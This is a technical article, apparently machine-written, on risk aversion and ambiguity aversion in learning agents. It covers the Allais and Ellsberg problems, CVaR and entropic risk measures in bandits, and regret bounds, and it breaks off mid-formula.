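# Risk aversion over outcomes and ambiguity aversion over hypotheses in learning agents

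## Two kinds of uncertainty a learning agent faces

Risk aversion is a preference for less variable outcomes when the agent knows the probabilities. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. People tend to call both caution, because both make an agent turn down options that look good on average. A gambler who refuses to stake $1,000 on a fair coin is risk-averse, since he knows the odds and dislikes the spread of results. A gambler who will bet on a coin he has inspected, but refuses the same bet on a coin that may be bent either way, is ambiguity-averse, even if he enjoys gambling.

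A learning agent is a person or program that chooses repeatedly and adjusts its choices to the results. It may know an action's reward distribution, which is the probability of each possible reward, without knowing what the next reward will be. Decision theorists call this risk. The agent may also be unsure which reward distribution it faces, which is usually called ambiguity or Knightian uncertainty. A hypothesis is a candidate description of the environment, including what each action may produce, so ambiguity is uncertainty about which hypothesis is right.

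Ambiguity is common outside gambling. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, entered the medical details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk. The calculators gave estimates from 25% to 53% for his chance of developing the disease within ten years, so he has no agreed figure for his risk.

The economist Frank Knight gave the distinction its best-known form. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, by calculation or from statistics of past cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others and count. For a single decision, he saw "no difference for conduct" between the two. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, warn against reading too much into Knight, because he thought that people without objective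 probabilities would form their own estimates and act on those. The distinction mattered to him because firms can insure against measurable risks but not the rest. Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg introduced the term "ambiguity" and the examples that made it a problem for decision theory.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under risk. It starts from lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function u gives every outcome a number that measures how much the agent values it. The agent then ranks lotteries by their average utility. In the notation of Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, the agent likes lottery p at least as much as lottery q exactly when

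Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome xᵢ. Risk aversion enters through the shape of u. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, a sure $50 beats an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Expected utility theory rests on a few conditions about preferences, and the contested one is the independence axiom. It requires that, for any third lottery r and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, the agent prefer p to q if and only if it prefers "p with probability α, otherwise r" to "q with probability α, otherwise r". The reasoning is that r is equally likely on both sides, so it should not affect the preference. Every expected utility maximizer obeys the axiom, because the term (1−α) Σ rᵢ u(xᵢ) appears in both averages and cancels. Preferences that violate independence therefore cannot be represented by the expected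 value of any utility function. Conversely, an agent whose preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent behaves as though it maximized the expected value of some u.

The theory so far assumes that the probabilities are given. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to cases where they are not. He proved that an agent whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility under a single probability distribution over the possible states of the world, called a prior. The sure-thing principle, his counterpart to the independence axiom, requires that a choice between two actions not depend on their outcomes in events where both have the same outcome. The two conditions are similar, and early writers often conflated them, but Mongin stresses that they are not mathematically equivalent.

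### The bandit problem and regret

The bandit problem is one of the simplest models of learning from experience. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and observes a reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) starts from the stochastic version, in which each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent does not know, and each reward is independent of earlier rounds.

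Researchers usually score such an agent by its regret, a benchmark total minus what the learner obtained. The ordinary benchmark is the expected reward of the best arm. If μ* is that expected reward and r₁, …, r_N are the rewards the agent collects over N rounds, the expected regret is

N μ* − E[r₁ + … + r_N].

An agent that knew the best arm from the start would have zero regret. A learner has to spend some rounds finding out.

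The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far and picks the arm with the highest sum. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often. For K arms with rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy quotes a guarantee that expected regret over N rounds is at most 8√(KN ln N) + 3K. With three arms, this bound is about 0.42 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.05 per round over a million. No algorithm can do much better in every environment, because every policy has a regret of at least √(KN)/10 in some environment. The bonus makes UCB favor arms it has little data on, the reverse of ambiguity aversion. An agent built to minimize ordinary regret is therefore a poor model of either risk aversion or ambiguity aversion.

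### Three arms

An agent might face a bandit with three arms. Arm S (safe) always gives a reward of 0.3. Arm G (gamble) gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.6 and otherwise gives 0. Arm U (unknown odds) also gives 1 or 0, but the agent knows only that the probability of a 1 is between 0.4 and 0.8.

The ordinary regret of a fixed choice depends on U's true probability, which the agent does not know. An agent that always plays G has no regret if that probability is 0.5. If it is 0.7, the agent's expected regret is 0.1 per round, or 100 over a thousand rounds.

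A rule for choosing among the arms must assign each arm a number. The table shows three such rules applied to a single round.

| Rule | S | G | U | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, U at its midpoint of 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | G and U tie, then S |
| CVaR at level 25%, U at its midpoint | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | S, then G and U tie |
| Worst-case expected reward | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | G, then U, then S |

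CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average reward in the worst fraction of cases, here the worst quarter. G gives no reward in 40% of cases, so its worst quarter contains only zeros. U at its midpoint has the same reward distribution as G, so it has the same CVaR. Even if U's probability of reward were as high as 0.8, zeros would fill four fifths of the worst quarter and the average there would be 0.2. S gives 0.3, so the CVaR agent plays S whatever it believes about U.

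The worst-case rule scores each option by its lowest expected reward over all the probabilities the agent regards as possible. S and G each have only one reward distribution, so their scores are their means. U's score falls to 0.4. The rule takes the minimum over probabilities but still averages the rewards. An agent that compared the options by their single worst reward would choose S, whose worst reward is 0.3, compared with 0 for both G and U.

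The CVaR agent ranks S first, while the worst-case agent ranks it last. The CVaR agent gives up half the average reward to avoid rewards of zero, and is indifferent between G and U. The worst-case agent does not mind variation in rewards, so it ranks S below G, as an agent maximizing the mean would. It does value known odds, and would prefer an arm with a known success probability of 0.45 to U, although U's midpoint is 0.6.

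Expected utility can also lead an agent to choose S. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the agent prefers S to G whenever u(0.3) exceeds 0.6. A square-root utility function is not curved enough, since it gives u(0.3) a value of about 0.55, but raising the payoff to the power 0.4 gives about 0.62. If the agent assigns U a probability of 0.6, however, every utility function gives G and U the same expected utility, because the two arms are then the same lottery. An agent that strictly prefers G to U therefore either assigns U a probability below 0.6 or is not maximizing expected utility. A single choice cannot show which explanation is correct, so Ellsberg's problems use two choices.

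### The Allais problem

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published a challenge to expected utility that involves only risk, because every probability is stated. People choose between gambles 1A and 1B, then between 2A and 2B. Allais used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters changed to $1 million and $5 million.

| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
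|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | – | 100% | – |
| 1B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 2A | – | 11% | 89% |
| 2B | 10% | – | 90% |

People usually choose 1A and 2B. Many will not give up a certain fortune for a gamble with a 1% chance of leaving them with nothing. In the second pair, they will probably end with nothing either way, and the 10% and 11% chances of winning look much alike, so they choose the prize that is five times larger.

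No utility function fits both choices. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. Preferring 1A to 1B means

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0), and so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring 2B to 2A means

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), and so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other.

This shows that some part of expected utility theory has failed, but not which axiom. Mongin traces the failure to independence using an extra lottery L, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Lottery 1A is an 11% chance of $1 million plus an 89% chance of $1 million. Lottery 1B is an 11% chance of L plus an 89% chance of $1 million. Lotteries 2A and 2B have the same 11% parts as 1A and 1B, respectively, but their 89% part pays nothing. Under independence, the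 89% part shared within each pair should not affect the choice, so both pairs reduce to a choice between $1 million and L. The argument assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities, and a defender of independence can reject that assumption instead.

It is less clear how often people choose this way than the example's fame suggests. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It appears most reliably with huge imaginary prizes. In one such experiment, by John Conlisk, 43.6% of 236 people made the usual pair of choices, 6.8% made the opposite pair, and 49.6% were consistent with expected utility. With small prizes, the violations can almost disappear. In a laboratory study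 cited by Blavatskyy and colleagues, 4 of 79 people violated expected utility in either direction when the money was imaginary, and 6 of 74 did when it was real.

Researchers also dispute the common-ratio version of the problem, which scales down the winning probabilities of both options by the same factor. McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024 that an expected utility maximizer who sometimes chooses at random can produce the apparent violation, and they found no systematic effect when they asked people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply that the valuation method is also biased. They count a violation only when the majority choice flips between the two pairs, a test that random noise does not distort in the models they examine. By that standard,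 41% of 143 earlier experimental studies show the effect and 7% show its reverse.

For a designed agent, these frequencies matter less than the algebra. According to Mongin, Allais meant the example as a claim about the "rational man", and economists only later treated it as a finding about real people. Anyone who builds an agent faces Allais's question of whether a sensible decision rule may choose 1A and 2B.

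### The Ellsberg problems

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described choices in which some of the probability information is missing. He defined ambiguity as a quality of the available information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity".

The two-urn problem has a known urn, with 50 red and 50 black balls, and an unknown urn, with 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws a ball from the urn specified in the bet.

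| Bet | Urn | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-red | 50 red, 50 black | $100 | $0 |
| Known-black | 50 red, 50 black | $0 | $100 |
| Unknown-red | 100 balls, mix unknown | $100 | $0 |
| Unknown-black | 100 balls, mix unknown | $0 | $100 |

People typically do not care which colour they bet on within an urn. Most of the people Ellsberg informally asked preferred the known urn both when betting on red and when betting on black. Suppose such a person assigns probability q to red in the unknown urn. Preferring the known urn for red means that q is below ½. Preferring it for black means that 1 − q is below ½, and therefore that q is above ½, so no value of q is consistent with both preferences.

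Kosoy gives a version of the argument that uses prices and does not require the agent to believe the known urn is fair. If an agent values money linearly and has some prior for each urn, the two bets on one urn must be worth $100 together, since exactly one of them will pay. The agent therefore cannot value both unknown-urn bets below both known-urn bets, though people usually do.

The three-colour problem needs only one urn. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown mix.

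| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

*Black and yellow balls number 60 together.*

The frequent pattern here is to prefer a bet on red to one on black, but a bet on black-or-yellow to one on red-or-yellow. Let R, B and Y be the agent's probabilities for the three colours. The first preference requires R > B, while the second requires B + Y > R + Y, and so B > R. This contradiction arises for any utility function that ranks $100 above nothing, so no single prior can explain both preferences.

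The table also shows how the usual choices violate the sure-thing principle, which says that a payoff common to both bets should not affect the choice between them. The first two bets both pay $0 on yellow, and the last two differ from them only in paying $100 on yellow. That change affects which bet has known odds. When yellow pays nothing, red wins with probability exactly ⅓, while black wins with a probability anywhere from 0 to ⅔. When yellow pays $100, black-or-yellow wins with probability exactly ⅔, while red-or-yellow wins with a probability anywhere from ⅓ to 1. The usual choice in each pair is the bet with the known probability. The Allais problem also changes a common payoff, but there the change removes a certainty and leaves every probability known.

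Ellsberg reported that many people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after he had explained the conflict with the axioms. Ellsberg also found that people were somewhat less reluctant to bet on the unknown urn after seeing a sample of two or four balls from it, split evenly between the colours, but the pattern remained.

Later experiments suggest that only some people are ambiguity-averse. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a review of 40 Ellsberg experiments in which slightly more than half of the subjects showed ambiguity aversion. In its own study, which asked people to rate how strongly they disbelieved each possibility, only 6.4% did. That is a large difference for a change of method, although rating disbelief is quite different from choosing a bet.

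Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed a richer task. In it, 154 people divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in a different one of three states. One state had a known probability of ⅓, and the other two shared the remaining ⅔ in unknown proportions, as in the three-colour urn. Subjects could avoid the ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two uncertain assets. Expected utility fitted choices about as well as in a matching experiment where all three probabilities were known, but rival models had more room to improve on it when probabilities were unknown. The average subject was mildly ambiguity-averse, and subjects differed widely. A model that weighs the best and worst cases was the better fit for 42.9% of subjects, and a model with a single uniform prior was the better fit for 44.8%.

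### What the views disagree about

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion and imprecise probabilities as separate challenges to expected utility theory. Not everyone accepts the separation. A strict Bayesian holds that a probability distribution can represent any uncertainty, so U at 0.6 is the same as G for a single round. Gilboa and Marinacci object that such an agent can never answer "I don't know", and that a prior chosen for lack of a better one is a weak basis for an important decision. Others keep a single prior over hypotheses and make the agent cautious in how it averages across them. Still others claim that one formula covers caution about both outcomes and hypotheses, so the CVaR row and the worst-case row differ only in where the formula is applied.

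One way to test these positions against each other is to check which of them yield the usual choices in the Allais problem, the Ellsberg problems, or both. A second is to compare regret. An agent that always plays S is optimal by the CVaR row of the table but loses 0.3 per round by either of the other two, so it is an open question when a guarantee for one benchmark implies anything about another. A third is to examine how evidence affects caution. If U's probability is fixed, a thousand trials will usually pin it down to within about three percentage points, but the next reward will be as unpredictable as before. If the probability can move between 0.4 and 0.8 from round to round, it is much less clear what the agent can learn from a thousand trials.

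## Caution as a risk measure on the reward distribution

Much of the bandit literature treats caution as a preference about the spread of rewards. On this view, a cautious agent learns each arm's reward distribution from data, as any learner would, and separately ranks the distributions with a risk measure, a rule that turns a reward distribution into one number (here, higher is always better). If the agent does not know which environment it is in, it lacks data that more rounds will provide, so it needs no special attitude toward unknown odds.

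The best argument for this view is a medical example in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (Rivera Cardoso and Xu, 2018), in which doctors treat patients one after another with a new drug and learn the right dose as they go. The dose that works best for the average patient might seriously harm 5% of patients, while a slightly less effective dose harms nobody. With more data, the doctors could learn exactly how often the harm occurs, but even if they knew every probability, how much average benefit to give up to prevent it would still be a question of preference. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (Baudry, Gautron and colleagues, 2020) applies the same approach to farming, with an algorithm that recommends planting dates for maize. The level of caution reflects what the practitioner cares about beyond the average yield.

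Keeping the two tasks apart is also practical because the same data can be used with different attitudes to risk. A farmer who becomes more cautious after a bad year, for example, does not have to relearn how maize grows. *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a single algorithm that works for a broad class of risk measures, even when extreme rewards are fairly common.

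### Three risk measures

Sani, Lazaric and Munos (2013) point out in *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* that researchers have no agreed definition of risk. Much of the work on bandits uses one of three measures.

Mean-variance comes from the theory of investment portfolios. In the form that Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan (2022), in *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits*, use, the score of an arm with mean μ and variance σ² is

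γμ − σ²,

where γ is the agent's tolerance for risk. Arm S never varies, so its score is 0.3γ. Arm G has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its score is 0.6γ − 0.24. The agent therefore prefers S if γ is below 0.8 and G if it is above. A drawback of mean-variance is that it penalizes unusually good rewards as well as bad ones. At γ = 0.5, the agent would rather have nothing for certain than a free 10% chance of 1, because the variance of 0.09 outweighs half the mean of 0.1.

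CVaR at level a looks only at the worst fraction a of cases, and researchers usually calculate it as

CVaR_a(X) = max over b of { b − (1/a) E[max(b − X, 0)] }.

Here b is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall of the reward X below b, counted as zero when X is at least b. The best threshold is the reward at the edge of the worst fraction a of outcomes. For G, the expression in braces equals b(1 − 0.4/a) for any b between 0 and 1. If a is 40% or less, the best b is 0 and the CVaR is 0. If a is larger, the best b is 1 and the CVaR is 1 − 0.4/a, which rises to the mean of 0.6 at a = 1. The CVaR of S is 0.3 at every level, so the agent switches from S to G when a rises above 4/7, or about 57%.

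Entropic risk is the value −(1/t) ln E[exp(−tX)], where a larger t means more caution. It is the sure reward that an agent with the utility function u(x) = (1 − exp(−tx))/t would accept in exchange for the arm. As *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) explains, a positive t describes a risk-averse agent and a negative t a risk-seeking one, and the value approaches the mean as t approaches zero. For G at t = 2 it is

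−½ ln(0.4 + 0.6e⁻²) ≈ 0.366,

which is more than the 0.3 that S gives at every t. The agent switches to S when t exceeds about 2.75. For small t, entropic risk is close to the mean minus t/2 times the variance. For G at t = 2, this approximation gives 0.36.

| Risk measure | S | G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, γ = 1 | 0.3 | 0.36 | G |
| Mean-variance, γ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | S |
| CVaR at 75% | 0.3 | 0.47 | G |
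| CVaR at 25% | 0.3 | 0 | S |
| Entropic risk, t = 2 | 0.3 | 0.366 | G |
| Entropic risk, t = 5 | 0.3 | 0.18 | S |

Each measure can favor either arm, so the choice between S and G mostly reflects how cautious the agent is. The measures differ more in structure. An entropic agent maximizes expected utility and so obeys the independence axiom, while CVaR and mean-variance agents can violate it. CVaR can also be written as the worst-case expected reward over a set of altered distributions, and the claim that risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are the same is based on formulas of this kind.

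### Indifference between known and unknown odds

A rule is law-invariant if it gives equal value to any two options with the same reward distribution. All three risk measures have this property because their formulas contain only the possible rewards and their probabilities. *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee, 2014) includes the property in the definition of its bandit problem. The risk measure's only input is an arm's reward distribution, so the score doesn't depend on how the agent came to know that distribution.

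Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about arm U, that its probability of paying 1 is 0.4 and that it is 0.8, and finds them equally likely. Its overall probability of a 1 in the next round is then

½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.6.

That matches G, so every law-invariant rule, not only CVaR, gives the two arms the same score for that round. This holds for any prior with mean 0.6, however wide. Even if the agent had seen G pay out a million times and had never tried U, it would be indifferent between playing them next.

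The indifference requires the agent to average over its hypotheses before it applies the risk measure, and the reverse order can give a different answer. At a level of 50%, U's CVaR is 0 if its probability is 0.4 and is 0.6 if its probability is 0.8, for an average of 0.3. G's CVaR at that level is only 0.2, so an agent that averaged the CVaRs would prefer U, whose odds are unknown. Someone who holds the taste view has no reason to average the CVaRs, since what matters is the spread of the rewards the agent will actually receive. On that view, a person who strictly prefers G to U for one round, while believing that U's probability averages 0.6, is reacting to something other than risk.

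### How a CVaR bandit algorithm learns

Several algorithms adapt UCB to CVaR. One of them is Bernstein-UCB, from Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the n rewards it has received from an arm and computes their average shortfall below every threshold b. Together, these averages describe the arm's estimated reward distribution.
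2. It subtracts a bonus of √(2aL/n) + L/n from the shortfall. With K arms, N rounds and an accepted failure probability of δ, L is ln(KN/δ). A smaller shortfall means a higher CVaR, so the bonus makes the arm look better than the data suggest.
3. It puts the reduced shortfall into the CVaR formula, finds the best threshold, and uses the result as the arm's score.
4. It plays the arm with the highest score and records the reward.

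Suppose an agent knows the distributions of S and G but knows nothing about U except that it pays 0 or 1. U's true probability is 0.6, the level is 25%, δ is 1%, and there are 10,000 rounds. The scores of S and G stay at 0.3 and 0. U's score starts far above both and falls as the agent plays U, dropping below 0.3 after about 1,700 plays. From then on, the agent plays S.

CVaR regret is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the best arm's CVaR and the chosen arm's CVaR. Each play of U adds 0.3, so the agent's CVaR regret is about 510. The agent needed these plays to rule out that U was the better arm. So it penalizes variable rewards but, like ordinary UCB, favors the arm it has the least data on.

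Baudry and colleagues distinguish algorithms that add a bonus to an estimated CVaR from those that build an optimistic reward distribution. The latter use a bound on the largest error in the estimated cumulative distribution, the function that gives the probability of a reward at or below each value. According to a lemma in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels* (2025), the resulting error in CVaR is at most that largest error times the range of rewards, divided by the CVaR level a. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.03 in the distribution can become an error of 0.12 in the CVaR at 25%. Baudry and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which relies on random variation instead of a bonus. Their agent randomly reweights each arm's past rewards, computes the CVaR of the reweighted rewards, and plays the arm with the highest result. In their maize simulations, this did better than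 the upper-confidence algorithms.

The proof for Bernstein-UCB uses a concentration inequality, which bounds how far an average of random samples is likely to be from its expected value. With high probability, the average shortfall in an arm's past rewards differs from the true expected shortfall by no more than the bonus. The best arm's score is then at least its true CVaR. Any arm the agent plays instead must have a higher score, so the regret in that round is at most the amount by which the agent overestimates that arm's CVaR. That amount shrinks as the plays accumulate.

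This step needs a fixed distribution for each arm. *Index-Based Policy for Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit* (Xu, Haskell and Ye, 2018) explicitly assumes, for its own algorithm, that successive rewards from an arm are independent draws from one distribution and that playing an arm does not change any distribution. If U's probability moves between 0.4 and 0.8 from round to round, its average reward will still be close to the average of its past probabilities, but neither average limits what the next probability will be. There is then "no single CVaR to estimate", as *Risk Averse Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Benac and Godin, 2021) puts it, and no general concentration bound can cover every way an arm might change. The paper's method gives more weight to recent rewards, which helped in its simulations, but assumes that distributions do not change too sharply. The claim that more data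 will remove uncertainty about the environment also depends on the distributions being fixed.

### Each arm, the pooled rewards or the total

An agent that plays many rounds can apply a risk measure in at least three ways. It can score each arm it chooses with the measure and average the scores, as CVaR regret does. It can pool all the rewards it receives and measure the risk of the pool. Or it can add the rewards up and measure the risk of the total. All three lead to the same choices when the agent cares only about the mean, but they can lead to different choices when the agent is cautious.

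If an agent plays S half the time and G half the time, the average CVaR of its choices at 25% is (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15. Over a long run, its pooled rewards consist of 20% zeros, 50% rewards of 0.3 and 30% ones. The worst quarter contains all the zeros and enough rewards of 0.3 to make up the remaining 5%, so its average is

(0.20 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.3)/0.25 = 0.06.

The pooled figure is lower because the zeros from G displace the rewards of 0.3 from S. In the total, by contrast, good and bad rounds offset each other.

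| Always play | Average CVaR of the arms | CVaR of pooled rewards | CVaR of the total over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.3 | 0.3 | 300 |
| G | 0 | 0 | about 580 |
| S and G equally | 0.15 | 0.06 | about 436 |

*All at a level of 25%, with long-run values for the pooled rewards.*

An agent that applies CVaR to the total should play G in all 1,000 rounds, although G is the worst choice by the other two targets. The preference switches from S to G at only five rounds. Four plays of G have a total CVaR of 1.18, just under the 1.2 for S, while five plays have 1.61, compared with 1.5. The right target depends on who receives the rewards. If every reward goes to a different patient, a good result for one does not make up for harm to another. An investor who can wait for the total has less reason to care about any single round.

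Rivera Cardoso and Xu distinguish between regret on the arms and regret on the pooled rewards, and suggest that a player could reasonably care about either. Using the pooled rewards creates what Sani and colleagues call exploration risk. For example, if one arm always pays 0.3 and another always pays 0.9, both have zero variance. An upper-confidence algorithm that only minimizes variance ranks them equally and alternates between them, so the pooled rewards have a variance of 0.09 no matter how long it plays. Zimin and colleagues avoid the pooled definition of regret because it can punish an agent for switching between equally good arms.

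Pooling rewards across arms causes less trouble with conditional value at risk (CVaR). *A General Approach to Multi-Armed Bandits Under Risk Criteria* (Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi, 2018) uses the fact that CVaR is convex in the reward distribution, so a mixture of arms never has a higher CVaR than the average of the arms' own CVaRs. An agent therefore can't do better over a long run than always playing the arm with the highest CVaR, although over a short run the best plan may switch arms depending on the rewards so far.

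*Preference-centric Bandits* (Tatlı, Mukherjee et al., 2025) extends this to a large family of measures that reweight the probability of exceeding each reward level. A single arm always does as well as any mixture if the reweighting function is convex, as it is for CVaR, but mixing arms is best in at least some bandits if the function is strictly concave. For example, Gini deviation, a measure of spread, equals p(1 − p) for an arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Arms with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 each have a Gini deviation of 0.09, but an equal mixture of them has 0.25. A planner of security patrols might want to maximize such a measure because unpredictable patrols are harder to avoid.

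The choice of target also changes what law invariance implies for U. Over two rounds, an agent that considers U's probability equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 expects two zeros with probability 0.20, compared with 0.16 for G. One zero from U makes another more likely because both depend on the same unknown probability. The entropic risk of the total at t = 2 is about 0.67 for two plays of U and 0.73 for two plays of G, so the agent is no longer indifferent. Even with a single prior and a law-invariant rule, it avoids the unknown odds when it has to commit to one arm for both rounds. It does so out of ordinary risk aversion, because the total from U is more spread out.

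### Regret bounds for CVaR

Early upper-confidence algorithms for CVaR had regret bounds of order K ln N/(a²Δ), where Δ is the CVaR gap between the best and second-best arms. Baudry and colleagues found the lower bound on regret for each set of arms as N grows large, and proved that their Thompson sampling algorithms match it. *Risk-sensitive Bandits* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Tatlı and colleagues, listed as an open problem a general lower bound for their wider family of measures. Later that year, Lee and colleagues derived lower bounds that depend on the gaps between arms for the class of measures their algorithm covers.

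Those results describe a fixed set of arms. Wang and colleagues also asked how bad CVaR regret can be in the hardest environment for a given number of rounds. For levels below one half and enough rounds, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below

(1/(24e)) √((K − 1)N/a).

The proof uses arms that are hard to tell apart. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 1 − a and 0 otherwise, so the worst fraction a of its outcomes are all 0 and its CVaR is 0. The other gives 1 with probability 1 − a + ε and has a CVaR of ε/a. A learner needs roughly a/ε² plays to distinguish them. With N rounds to divide among K arms, it cannot reliably detect an ε much smaller than √(aK/N), and choosing the wrong arm at that ε loses about √(K/(aN)) of CVaR in every round. The lower bound therefore includes a factor of 1/√a, which is 2 when a is 25% and 10 when a is 1%.

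Bernstein-UCB matches this rate except for logarithmic factors. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

4L√(KN/a) + 16KL²/a.

The constants in the bound are large, however. With three arms, a level of 25% and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.34 per round even after a million rounds. This is too loose to help in choosing among S, G and U, because an agent that never played S would lose only 0.3 per round. The example with 1,700 plays of U shows that the algorithm can do much better than its guarantee.

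In reinforcement learning, an action affects the agent's situation as well as its reward. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and fixed probabilities for the next state after each action. The agent plays episodes of H steps, and the usual target is the CVaR of the total reward in an episode. Wang and colleagues' agent chooses a threshold at the start and subtracts each reward from that threshold as it arrives. It tracks the remainder because its willingness to take risks depends on how much it has already earned.

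For m states, K actions, N episodes and total rewards between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound of order √(mKN/a). Their upper bound was √(mKN)/a, and they could close the gap only by assuming that total rewards vary smoothly, with no single value having positive probability. That excludes rewards like those of G and U, which are always 0 or 1. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) removed the assumption without changing the algorithm. The earlier proof had allowed the variance of the shortfall below the chosen threshold to be as large as 1. Chen showed that the average shortfall is at most a plus an estimation error. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is never greater than its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is also about a or less, which reduces the main term to √(mKN/a).

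Two smaller terms in Chen's bound still grow as 1/a. If we ignore logarithms and constants, the main term dominates only after about m²K²H⁴/a² episodes, provided that m³KH²/a is smaller than that. With 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps and a level of 25%, that is nine million episodes. The analysis also assumes that the agent already knows the reward distributions and only has to learn how the states change.

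The dependence on a is much weaker when CVaR applies to the learner's total regret instead of its rewards. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bounds the average regret in the worst fraction a of learning runs, under the least favorable prior over environments. For a below 25% and enough episodes, the lower bound grows as √(KN ln(1/(4a))). Lowering a from 1% to 0.1% raises this bound by about 31%, while √(1/a) more than triples. Six months earlier, *Instantiating Bayesian CVaR lower bounds in Interactive Decision Making Problems* (2026) gave similar lower bounds for two-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards and named larger bandits and Markov decision processes as the next step.

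When rewards are pooled across rounds, worst-case regret grows faster for mean-variance than for the mean. Vakili and Zhao, in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure* (2016), observed that regret on the pooled rewards is not a sum of per-round losses. Chang, Zhu and Tan, in *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (2020), report Vakili and Zhao's worst-case lower bound as N^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for the √N rate that applies to the mean.

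### Bounds for entropic risk

Entropic risk is easier to plan with than CVaR. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the risk of a total can be computed step by step, and the agent need not track what it has already earned. If rounds are independent, their entropic risks add up. At t = 2, a hundred plays of G are worth 36.6 and a hundred plays of S are worth 30, so the preference does not reverse as it did with CVaR. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) cites a proof that, among risk measures based on utility functions, only the entropic family has this kind of consistency over time.

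It can be very hard to learn, though. If total rewards lie between 0 and B, a total of 0 counts e^(tB) times as much in the formula as a total of B, so a disaster can dominate the result even if the agent would need about e^(tB) episodes to see it once. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives the same explanation for the exponential factor in its bounds, and notes that knowing only the range of the rewards is not enough to avoid that factor.

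Recent papers have tightened the upper bounds. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, from May 2026, studies how many episodes an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy. It removes an extra exponential factor from earlier results, leaving e^(tB), where B is now the largest total reward the agent can actually achieve. It also proves a lower bound for agents that must play episodes from the start and cannot sample any state they choose.

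*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from October, covers tasks without a fixed end, in which later rewards count for less. It applies entropic risk afresh at each step and lets the agent sample any state and action. If H is now the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, the known lower bound for an accuracy of ε is of order

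(mK/(ε²t²)) e^(tH),

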